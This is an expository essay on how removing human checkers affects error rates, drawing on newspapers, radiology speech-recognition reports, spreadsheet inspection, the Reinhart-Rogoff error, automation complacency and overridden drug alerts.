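A newspaper can print fewer errors overall even when one fewer person checks the reporters' work. Suppose a day's stories reach the typesetter with four reporters' mistakes that the editors missed, and the typesetter adds 20 more. The proofreader catches 90% of the typesetter's mistakes and happens to notice one of the reporters' four, so the newspaper prints two typesetting errors and three reporters' errors. If the newspaper instead sets type directly from the reporters' text and nobody proofreads it, it prints only the reporters' four errors. The total falls from five to four, but the additional reporter's error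 could be a wrong name or age, which does more harm than a transposed letter.

The little evidence on real error rates points the same way. *Effect of Electronic Editing on Error Rate of Newspaper* (*Journalism Quarterly*, 1979), a study from North Carolina, indicates that newspapers with fully electronic editing had fewer errors in spelling, punctuation, sentence construction, hyphenation and typography than newspapers without it. Retyping probably explains much of the difference in typography and spelling, but it less easily explains the difference in sentence construction. Editors may have done better work when they could change a sentence without cluttering the page, or better newspapers may have bought the equipment first. All five kinds of error are visible on the printed page, so the result doesn't show whether electronic editing affected factual errors.

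The new equipment also caused some errors. Time's *News by Computer*, an article from the early 1970s, describes a terminal with 47 more keys than a typewriter, one of which erased the whole story. Stories vanished, so the newspaper had the terminals modified. Early screens were also harder to read than paper. In a 1983 experiment, 32 people proofread texts of about 1,500 words on paper and on screen, and they were slower and less accurate on screen.

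But reporters and editors mostly liked the change. At the *Los Angeles Times*, stories from distant offices had taken hours or even days to reach an editor, and now took minutes. Locke also argues that the old arrangement had blurred responsibility for errors, because the newsroom and the production department both worked on the type. With the new system, writers and editors could vouch for what appeared in print. Locke led the project, so his account is likely to be favourable. He reports immediate savings in production but gives no amount, and the forecast return of 12.5% a year dates from the first attempt, which the newspaper abandoned. His colleagues' enthusiasm is still good evidence that they didn't see the system as a burden. One writer who had resisted it said it made him work better and faster.

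The *New York Times* converted its newsroom to computer terminals in July 1978. Rupp reports that US newspaper offices already had more than 10,000 terminals by then. Nan Robertson, a *Times* reporter who had lost the ends of her fingers to toxic shock syndrome, wrote her Pulitzer Prize-winning article about the disease on a terminal because the keys were easier to press.

### Copy editors take on the page as well

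Without typesetters and proofreaders, the copy editor was the main second reader of a story, correcting its language, looking for errors and writing the headline. *Horseshoes, stylebooks, wheels, poles, and dummies* (2015), an essay on newsroom tools, places the "age of the copy desk" between the 1920s and the 1970s. After that, copy editors lost power but took on more tasks.

The main addition was pagination, assembling the whole newspaper page on a screen. Until then, production staff had cut out strips of printed text and pasted them onto a board. In Fleischman's *The Magic Kingdom of Technology* (1977), Allan Siegal, an editor at the *New York Times*, explains why newspapers were slow to buy pagination systems. A printer cost his newspaper $27,000 a year plus benefits, so replacing a printer at a Linotype with a typist at a terminal saved money. But pagination replaced a semi-skilled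 worker holding a knife with a well-paid editor at an expensive computer. Sassone would later raise much the same objection to managers making their own charts. Siegal expected newspapers to adopt pagination as costs fell, and they did.

He also mentions that in 1974 the *New York Times* signed an 11-year contract with its printers that let it automate the composing room without limit. In return, the paper guaranteed the printers jobs for life, though it would not replace those who left. The contract offered nothing to the editors who would take over some of the printers' work.

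By the end of the 1980s copy editors were unhappy. According to Poynter (2002), a US journalism institute, pagination gave them more tasks and left some caught between editing words, designing pages and managing production. In a 1989 report, the American Society of Newspaper Editors called them "disillusioned gatekeepers", who were more likely than anyone else in the newsroom to say they would choose a different career. In 1993 two professors concluded that copy editors were the journalists most likely to burn out, especially young ones with several different tasks. Pagination was only part of the reason, along with low pay and late shifts, and being unhappy doesn't necessarily make a copy editor miss more errors.

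Seares, who was an editor, is more relaxed about the same change. At his newspaper, proofreading became part of copy editing, which then became part of page editing. The page editor corrects the stories, writes headlines and captions, chooses the photograph and does the layout. Seares doesn't think this is too much work, because a page usually has only three or four stories. He denies that combining the jobs explains why newspapers now seem to have more typing errors, though he accepts that fewer people read a story before it appears.

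The Bay Area Editors' Forum's *Editorial Services Guide* points out that when publishers merge several stages of production into one, errors that would once have been corrected in a manuscript or an early proof come to light much closer to publication. That leaves less chance of catching them all.

In the 2000s, newspapers began to cut the copy editors themselves. *The Quality-Control Quandary* (Stepp, 2009) reports that the number of copy editors at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* fell from more than 40 to about 21. Falling revenue was probably a bigger cause than software. The newspaper's managers deliberately cut more editors than reporters because they thought reporters set the newspaper apart. One deputy managing editor said that a story now had to be ready to print when the reporter sent it. A reporter there recalled writing that a woman had lost her right arm in a car crash and, six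 paragraphs later, that it was her left. He took the blame, but said he would like to think that a reasonably staffed copy desk would have caught the mistake.

A story could go online before a second person had read it. Between 40 and 50 people at the *Post-Dispatch* could publish directly to its website. Editing Research's *How Important Is Copyediting in Online News* (2021) describes a survey by the journalism researcher John Russial of 210 newspapers with online editions. Of the 155 that replied, about half always copy-edited their online stories and more than 15% never did, according to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *Journal online stories often unedited and selling news slogans*. Some of the checking then passed to readers. When a *Post-Dispatch* sportswriter confused the names of two candidates for a coaching job, readers pointed it out in the comments and the newspaper fixed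 it within minutes. This works less well for mistakes that only the people in the story could spot.

The *Post-Dispatch* also counted its published corrections, which fell from more than 800 a year between 2002 and 2005 to 771 in 2006, 636 in 2007 and 546 in 2008. The editor who kept the count attributed part of the drop to the newspaper's shrinking size. Its news staff fell from about 340 to about 210 over roughly the same period, so corrections per journalist hardly changed. A correction also appears only if somebody notices and reports the error, and several reporters told Stepp that readers were complaining about more small mistakes than before.

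Still, halving the number of copy editors didn't raise corrections per journalist, though it should have if copy editors had been catching a large share of the serious errors. One reason it didn't may be the rules for reporters that the newspaper introduced in 2006. Reporters had to ask people to spell their names, for example, and go over the spelling again before ending the interview. A copy editor at the office can't do that check, because a wrong but plausible spelling looks fine on the page.

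## How well doctors and spreadsheet authors caught errors, 1990 to 2018

The *Post-Dispatch* could count only the errors that somebody reported. The evidence from hospitals is better, because researchers have reviewed finished medical records and counted the errors themselves. Much of this work concerns radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. A radiologist used to dictate a report, a medical transcriptionist typed it, and the radiologist read and signed the typed version. In the late 1990s, hospitals began to replace transcriptionists with speech recognition, and radiologists had to correct the program's text themselves before signing.

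### Radiologists without typists

*Voice Recognition Dictation* (Pezzullo, Tung and colleagues, 2008) compared two ways of producing radiology reports: speech recognition and typing by a transcriptionist. The speech recognition reports took 50% longer to dictate even though they were 24% shorter, so each word took almost twice as long. Before sign-off, 90% of them contained errors, compared with 10% of the typed reports. The radiologists' own checking corrected about three fifths of the faulty reports, but 35% of the speech recognition reports still contained errors after sign-off, a higher share than in the typed reports before sign-off.

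Using average salaries, Pezzullo and colleagues estimated that the extra dictation time cost $6.10 a case, or $76,250 a year. Like the managers in Sassone's offices, the radiologists were doing lower-paid people's work at their own rate of pay. All the radiologists who answered an informal survey disliked the system. The researchers worked in a radiology department, so they may not have been neutral about who should do the typing.

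At Aberdeen Royal Infirmary in Scotland, doctors complained that radiology reports had become less accurate since the hospital introduced speech recognition. Researchers there checked one week's reports from May 2002 and, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, found errors in 56 of 1,160 reports made with speech recognition (4.8%) and in 15 of 727 typed ones (2.1%). The meaning was unclear in 37 of these 71 reports, including one that called a liver "empty-handed dense". But three radiologists reviewed the errors and judged that none would have changed a patient's care. The software was also new to the hospital, which began using it in 2001.

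Sarah Basma and colleagues found a much wider gap in breast-imaging reports at a Toronto hospital. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports*, 23% of 308 reports made with speech recognition had at least one major error, compared with 4% of 307 typed reports. Basma's team called an error major if it affected the reader's understanding of the report. The major errors they listed for speech recognition include two where "no" was missing or wrongly added, and two wrong measurements. They also include 11 punctuation errors and four wrong verb tenses, so a major error wasn't necessarily one that could have harmed a patient.

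| Hospital | Stage of the count | Errors included | Speech recognition | Transcriptionist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rhode Island | Before sign-off | All | 90% | 10% |
| Rhode Island | After sign-off | All | 35% | Not given |
| Toronto | Final report | Those affecting the reader's understanding | 23% | 4% |
| Aberdeen | Final report | Errors in content | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The figures of 90% and 4.8% differ partly because the first comes from uncorrected drafts and the second from finished reports. Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. AuntMinnie's *Factors affecting error rate in speech recognition dictation* describes a count of almost 18,000 reports at a large US academic hospital, in which only 31.6% were free of errors. Longer reports are also more likely to contain an error. At one error per 1,000 words, a 100-word report has about a 10% chance of containing one,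 and a 500-word report about 39%.

A systematic review, *Speech recognition in the radiology department*, covers studies in which 4.8% to 89% of speech-recognition reports contained errors, compared with 2.1% to 22% of typed reports. These ranges are so wide that comparing rates between hospitals tells us very little. Comparisons within one hospital are safer, and in Rhode Island, Toronto and Aberdeen, typed reports had fewer errors than speech-recognition reports.

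### Faster reports

In return, hospitals also got reports faster. *Benchmarking Clinical Speech Recognition and Information Extraction* lists turnaround times of 16 hours with speech recognition and 48 hours with a typist in more than forty US radiology practices, and 12 and 25 hours in a Finnish radiology department. With speech recognition, the Finnish department signed nearly two thirds of its reports in under an hour, compared with one third with a typist. A surgeon waiting for a scan result may well prefer getting a clumsily worded report sooner to waiting two days for a perfect one.

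Some reported gains are overstated. *Introduction of digital speech recognition in a specialised outpatient department* reports that the median time to finish a letter fell from 26 days to 4 when an outpatient department began using speech recognition in 2015. But the department had needed only 8 days between 2009 and 2011, so a fairer estimate is that speech recognition halved the time.

The review of radiology departments found that turnaround times fell by 35% to 99%, but most studies also found that radiologists spent longer dictating. So the department became more productive even though individual radiologists became less productive. Grudin saw something similar with meeting schedulers, except that radiologists couldn't refuse to cooperate if the hospital had stopped paying typists.

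### Why the speaker misses the error

Radiologists checking a report tend to read what they said instead of what is on the screen, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Voice recognition*. A transcriptionist, like a secretary taking dictation, was less prone to this. Basma and colleagues mention a suggestion that radiologists could catch more errors by rereading their reports six to 24 hours later. That might well work, but it would use up much of the time the software had saved.

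Radiologists also don't know how many of the reports they sign contain errors. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* cites a 2008 study by Quint in which 22% of reports contained errors, although the radiologists had estimated well under 10%. Radiologists who believe nearly all their reports are free of errors have little reason to read them more slowly.

Transcriptionists had also caught some of the radiologists' own mistakes. In the Radiological Society of North America's article *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports*, a Philadelphia radiologist recalls that good transcriptionists would notice an omission and send the report back before releasing it. Once they had gone, these checks "fell fully to the radiologist". Appleberry did similar checking for the college newspaper while setting its type.

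The Mayo Clinic later brought back the second reader for a quality-control project. In *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*, Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai had 13 transcriptionists proofread 213,977 reports that 147 radiologists had already signed. The work took 40 months, or about 20 reports per transcriptionist per working day. Checking after sign-off doesn't delay the report, but another doctor may act on it before anyone finds an error.

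### What each checker contributed

The radiology studies mostly compare one whole system with another, so they don't show how much of the checking the typist did and how much the doctor did. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, separated the two. They studied 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two US health care organisations, in Boston and Colorado. At both, software produced a draft, a transcriptionist corrected it while listening to the recording, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared it with all three versions. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

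| Version | Errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software draft | 8,161 | 468 | 138 of 217 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 of 217 |
| After the doctor's signature | 328 | 21 | 17 of 217 |

The transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors and 91% of the clinically significant ones. The doctors then removed 29% of the remaining errors, including about half of the remaining clinically significant ones. These are net figures, since a checker can also add errors.

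The transcriptionists had easier errors to find than the doctors did, such as a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry, and they could replay the recording. The doctors saw only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed, so the results don't show that transcriptionists are three times as good at checking. The doctors also seem to have concentrated on the errors that mattered, since they removed about half of the clinically significant ones but only 27% of the others. They added information to 59 notes and deleted some from 37, which a transcriptionist can't do because the recording doesn't contain what the doctor forgot to say.

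But some doctors clearly signed without reading. When a transcriptionist can't make out a word, she leaves a conspicuous row of question marks for the doctor to fill in. In 16 of the signed notes (7.4%), the question marks were still there, and in three of these the missing word was clinically significant. Other errors were much harder to see. One doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", which left a sentence that still read normally, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored the phrase.

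The doctors also caught a larger share of errors in some kinds of notes than in others. They removed about 59% of the remaining errors from notes on office visits, but only 16% from hospital discharge summaries and 19% from notes on operations. Zhou and colleagues don't establish why. Discharge summaries cover a whole hospital stay, so they may be harder to check from memory.

If the hospitals had dropped the transcriptionists, the doctors would have had to catch about 96% of the errors in the software's drafts to keep their signed notes as accurate. It's hard to believe they would have. In Rhode Island, radiologists checking such drafts left errors in more than a third of their reports. Even when two people Zhou and colleagues had trained to look for errors independently checked the same 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found.

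Removing the transcriptionists might not have sped up the notes much either, because most of the delay came from waiting for doctors to sign. Half of the corrected notes came back within about an hour, but the median doctor then took another 23 hours to sign, and one note waited 146 days. Other staff could read the notes in the meantime.

Doctors don't need a typist for everything they write. In an earlier study, the same research group found 0.45 errors per 100 words in notes that doctors typed themselves, about the same as the 0.42 in the speech-recognition notes after a transcriptionist had corrected them. A self-check can be good enough when the draft has few errors, but the software's drafts had more than seven per 100 words. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2016. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* cites studies in which medical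 staff worked faster and made fewer errors with speech recognition than with a keyboard.

### Two hours at the desk for each hour with patients

Correcting dictation is only part of doctors' clerical work. For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), observers followed 57 US doctors in four specialties for a total of 430 hours. The doctors spent 27.0% of the office day face to face with patients and 49.2% on electronic records and desk work. Even in the examination room, records and desk work took up 37.0% of their time. The 21 doctors who also kept diaries reported another one to two hours of work each night, mostly on the records.

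For every hour with patients, the doctors spent nearly two on records and desk work. This ratio doesn't show how much work computerisation added, though people often quote it that way, because the observers had no comparison from before computers, when doctors also wrote notes and filled in forms. The category also includes much that only a doctor can do, such as thinking about a test result on the screen. The evening work is better evidence of hidden labour, because it happens outside office hours and a clinic can increase it without paying anyone more. However, the practices were high-performing and had volunteered, so the figures might not hold elsewhere.

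### Spreadsheets without testers

Researchers could compare doctors' new arrangement with an earlier one, but most spreadsheet authors never had anyone to check their work. Before spreadsheets, a manager who wanted a computer model of next year's budget usually had to ask a programmer for it, and software departments tested their programs. With a spreadsheet, she could build the model herself in an afternoon. Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) credit spreadsheets with opening analysis to more people and speeding up decisions, but accept that a large share of spreadsheets contain errors.

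Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii spent decades collecting evidence on these errors. His 2016 paper, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, brings together inspections of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using. Inspectors typically spent several days on each and found errors in 94% of them. The share of cells that were wrong, reported for two of the inspections, was between 1.2% and 2.5%. In 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong.

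A few wrong cells are enough to spoil a large spreadsheet, because each result depends on many others. If each cell has a chance $e$ of being wrong and the final figure depends on $n$ of them, the chance of at least one error along the way is

$$P = 1-(1-e)^n$$

At the laboratory error rate of 3.9% per cell, a spreadsheet with 25 cells would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 100 cells would have a 98% chance. At 1.2%, the lowest rate from the inspections, the chance for 100 cells would still be 70%. Offices had once paid to have every punch card keyed twice because of a similar error rate.

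These numbers may not hold for every spreadsheet. Commercial auditors inspected most of the 85, so these were presumably large or important enough to justify the fee. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* also questions whether laboratory results apply to real offices, where nobody had watched closely enough to see people make mistakes as they built spreadsheets. Someone who uses the same spreadsheet every month may notice an odd-looking total, which a student in an experiment can't do.

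### One inspector and three inspectors

People are much worse at finding spreadsheet errors than at avoiding them. Panko reports that in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors. In a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, experienced users finished sooner than beginners but didn't find more errors.

*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) tested whether groups would find more errors than individuals. Panko planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 students to look for them, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and the groups found 83%. The groups only combined what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had spotted. In a later experiment, *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection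 & Correction* (2008), the participants never met. The researchers combined the individual results for every possible trio, which gave an average of 81%. A manager could therefore ask three people for separate lists of errors and combine them without holding a meeting.

The figure of 83% is lower than it would be if the three students' misses were unrelated. Someone who finds 63% misses 37%, so the chance that three such people all miss the same error would be

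$$0.37 \times 0.37 \times 0.37 \approx 0.05$$

and a group would find 95%. The students had worked separately, but they tended to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everybody. Adding more people of the same kind helps less and less. A different kind of check, such as comparing the total with last year's, could find errors that all three miss.

Inspection is also slow. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that the students in Panko's experiment took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas. If 3.9% of the formulas in an ordinary spreadsheet are wrong, 20 formulas contain an average of 0.78 errors. One inspector finds 63% of these, so each error found takes about an hour and a half of work. A second and third inspector spend another 90 minutes between them and raise the share to 83%, so each additional error takes nearly ten hours to find.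 One inspection looks worthwhile for almost any spreadsheet that people rely on, but two more are worthwhile only if a missed error would be expensive.

Most organisations hadn't paid for even one thorough inspection, which Panko blames on overconfidence. People remember the errors they caught but don't find out how many they missed. Panko's students were overconfident when they inspected alone, much as Quint's radiologists were about their reports. He is right that confidence is a poor guide to how many errors people catch, though the price of inspection must also be part of the reason organisations neglected it.

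He also warns that omissions are especially hard to find. An inspector can see that a formula adds the wrong cells, but to notice that something is missing, she has to know what should be there. In one of his experiments, more than half the errors were omissions, mainly because people forgot a number in the instructions, such as how many workers were in a building crew.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's missing rows

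The best-known spreadsheet error in economics was an omission in "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The paper compared economic growth in 20 advanced economies at different levels of public debt. From 1946 to 2009, it reported, growth averaged 2.8% or more when debt was below 90% of a country's annual output, and −0.1% when it was above. The paper became a standard argument for cutting public debt. It was the only evidence on debt and growth in the budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013, according to *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013).

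Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, kept failing to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result from public data. His teacher Robert Pollin assumed that Herndon had made the mistake. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), it took about a month to persuade him otherwise. Redoing the work independently had shown that something was wrong, but Herndon couldn't see what until April 2013, when Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet. A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

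Only Belgium made a difference to the −0.1%. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% in those years, and Reinhart and Rogoff had separately left out the years in which Australia and Canada did. That left seven countries (Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, in that order):

$$\frac{2.9+2.4+1.0+0.7-7.9+2.4-2.0}{7} \approx -0.1$$

The −7.9 for New Zealand was a second slip. The correct figure was −7.6, and someone had miscopied it from one sheet to another, which is exactly the kind of mistake that a second keying used to catch. Correcting it and adding Belgium's 2.6 gives

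$$\frac{2.9+2.4+1.0+0.7-7.6+2.4-2.0+2.6}{8} = 0.3$$

Together, the missing rows and the miscopied number lowered the average growth rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Herndon and colleagues put the correct figure at 2.2%, and the rest of the difference comes from decisions about data and method. New Zealand had five years of high debt, but the spreadsheet used only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That single year counted as much as 19 years of British data. Restoring the missing years for New Zealand, Australia and Canada raises the average to 1.9%, and then giving every year equal weight raises it to 2.2%. A cell-by-cell inspection would probably have found both slips and might have raised a question about New Zealand. It couldn't have settled how to weight the countries, because that is a question of whether the calculation is the right one.

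Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, accepted the error in the formula. While correcting it, they checked every cell and found a few blank ones that should have held numbers, which changed some results by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Panko recommends this kind of inspection, but they did it three years after publication. They also pointed out that their central finding concerned medians. Correcting the formula raised median growth above the 90% line from 1.6% to 1.9%, still about one point below the 2.9% in the next band down. It's hard to say whether any government would have acted differently if the formula had included the missing rows, since the error was small and many politicians wanted to cut debt anyway.

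The critics also had to correct their own paper. Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013) quotes two corrections to the first version. The critics had written "highest" debt category when they meant the lowest, and they had left Belgium out of their list of countries missing from the spreadsheet.

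## Why people who monitor reliable machines miss errors, 1983 to 2022

Speech recognition put errors in nine out of ten of the Rhode Island radiologists' drafts, so they had plenty to find. When a machine makes fewer errors, the person checking it tends to catch a smaller share of them. Much of the evidence comes from control rooms, cockpits and baggage scanners, where people watched for rare faults long before most office workers did.

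### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at industrial plants where a computer handled normal running. Designers had automated whatever they could, which left a human operator to watch the computer and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching, and that doing it makes them worse at taking over.

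An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting in a few steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may now control the plant like a beginner. He also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that much time. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later staff would never acquire those skills. The bank manager who complained about new staff in 1985 had noticed the same problem.

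In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth to argue that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Her claim is a little too strong. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a moving pointer for two hours and missed roughly one signal in six in the first half-hour and one in four after that. They still caught most of the signals, though missing a quarter would be unacceptable if each one were a dangerous fault. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

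Bainbridge's most serious argument is that the operator's task can be impossible even for someone who is alert. The company installs a computer because it uses more information than the operator and makes better decisions in less time. The operator can't check each decision as it happens, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. His judgement may not be good enough for that, because the company installed the computer to improve on it.

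This argument holds when checking a decision means making it again, but not when a result is easier to test than to produce. For example, a lawyer who couldn't have found a useful precedent can still look up whether the case exists. Office documents also don't change while someone reads them, and a reviewer rarely has to take over within seconds. So the argument applies better to monitoring a reactor than to checking most memos, and better to checking a sales forecast than to checking the list of last year's sales it is based on.

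Her remedies were mostly about practice and design. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators. The most reliable systems might need the most training, because operators get so little practice during normal work. She also wanted machines to fail obviously, since automatic controls can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. A transcriptionist's row of question marks is an obvious failure, but a prescription missing the words "as needed" is not. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

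### Busy people and steady machines

Psychologists call poor monitoring of a usually reliable machine "complacency". An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) suggests that the main problem is divided attention, rather than the laziness the word implies. Participants in a simulated cockpit kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participant then had to notice. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and went up and down for others.

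People with the steady system caught only about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four fifths for people whose system varied. But when watching the engine was their only task, people detected faults very efficiently with either system. So they could see the faults, but missed them because they were busy with something else.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reached the same conclusion from many more studies. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and it affects experts as well as beginners. A doctor with patients waiting, or a manager with her own deadlines, is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks, while a dedicated checker is closer to those with one. This is a good reason to pay somebody just to check, although Mackworth's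 volunteers had only one task and still got worse at it.

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. If a gauge is nearly always right, it makes sense to look at it rarely, and anyone who does so will occasionally miss a fault. He thought researchers should compare how often people look with how often they should. By that standard, some of the participants labeled complacent may have divided their time sensibly.

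Automation bias also leads people to follow a machine when it is wrong, in addition to missing what it missed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew the instruments were completely reliable. Giving checkers access to the correct information therefore doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

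### Errors that hardly ever occur

People also search less well when there is seldom anything to find. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in pictures somewhat like baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

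A better machine still leaves fewer errors after checking, even though checkers miss a larger share of them. In 1,000 of Wolfe's pictures, people would miss 35 targets if half the pictures had one (7% of 500), but only three if 1% did (30% of 10). The danger is that an organisation will assume checkers still catch 93% of errors. In the second case, it would expect 0.7 errors to get through and would get about four times as many.

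Part of the effect comes from how suspicious something has to look before people report it. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for decisions like this, gives the best threshold. Let $p$ be the share of items that contain an error, $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_m$ the cost of a miss. To keep the total cost as low as possible, a checker should report an error when

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no error})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_f}{C_m}$$

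If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1 when half the items are wrong and 99 when 1% are. So when errors become rarer, a checker who lets more doubtful cases through may be behaving sensibly. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at a 1% error rate goes back down to 1. Letting a gun onto an aircraft is much worse than opening a bag for nothing, so baggage screeners shouldn't raise their threshold much because guns are rare.

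Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people raise their threshold for reporting one by a large amount, but their ability to tell targets from other things doesn't reliably change. The shift was bigger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there was nothing to find. Most office checkers get far less feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. Small studies also reported larger shifts than big ones, which suggests that journals were more likely to publish dramatic results.

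Some misses are slips of the finger. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 20 people searched 1,400 pictures for tools, averaging less than three seconds per picture. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When only 2% of pictures contained a tool, people without this key missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. Many had seen the tool just after answering "no". A short delay in which a person can take back an approval, such as one given to a coding tool, might help in the same way.

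It's less clear how much of this applies to reading documents, because the experiments in the meta-analysis used scans, bags, objects, shapes and letters. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cite a large 2003 study in which the rarity of disease didn't significantly affect their accuracy. Later studies did find the effect in trained radiologists. Reading a contract is probably more like reading an X-ray than like spotting a hammer in three seconds, so the effect in offices may well be smaller than Wolfe's fourfold increase.

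### Drug alerts that doctors override

In a hospital's ordering system, the roles are reversed because the doctor decides and the computer checks. When a doctor orders a drug, the system compares the order with the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a possible problem, such as an allergy. The doctor then has to decide whether the alert matters.

Doctors usually override alerts from the software they use to enter orders. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. For alerts about possible drug interactions, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates an average override rate of 79.8%.

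Many of these alerts aren't worth acting on, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean negligence. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a system that produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders in under a year. The researchers compared 382 alerts with the patients' records and judged only 28 of them (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher. Still, if seven alerts in 100 matter, the override rate barely distinguishes a doctor with perfect judgement, who overrides 93, from one who dismisses all 100 unread.

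Doctors also override alerts because they have information that the computer lacks. The reasons Poly and colleagues list include a patient having taken the drug before without a reaction, an incorrect allergy record and an outdated list of medicines. Inaccurate records make alerts unreliable, as they do other edit checks.

The share of alert overrides that reviewers judged appropriate varied widely between studies, from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Even among intensive care units, reviewers judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate in one study and none in another. It seems unlikely that the doctors' decisions differed that much in quality, so the gap probably has a lot to do with the alerts and the reviewers' standards.

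Five of the 23 studies looked at whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients, and all five reported an increase in harm. If a doctor needs ten seconds to consider an alert, and 7.3% of alerts are relevant, finding each relevant one takes a little over two minutes. That time is well spent if it prevents a serious reaction. But each alert also interrupts other work, and a doctor who has just dismissed 13 irrelevant ones will find it hard to read the next carefully. Hospitals have tried to remove irrelevant alerts, for example by showing only severe interactions or taking the patient's laboratory results into account.

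### Who gets the blame

Suppose a doctor overrides the one alert in 14 that mattered. The record shows who clicked, but contains much less about who chose to show her the other 13. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares a human operator in this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the automated system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

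One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, which Elish doesn't deny, but she argues that an account of pilot error leaves out how the automation had shaped the situation, including how little practice pilots got at flying by hand at high altitude. She adds the question of blame to Bainbridge's argument.

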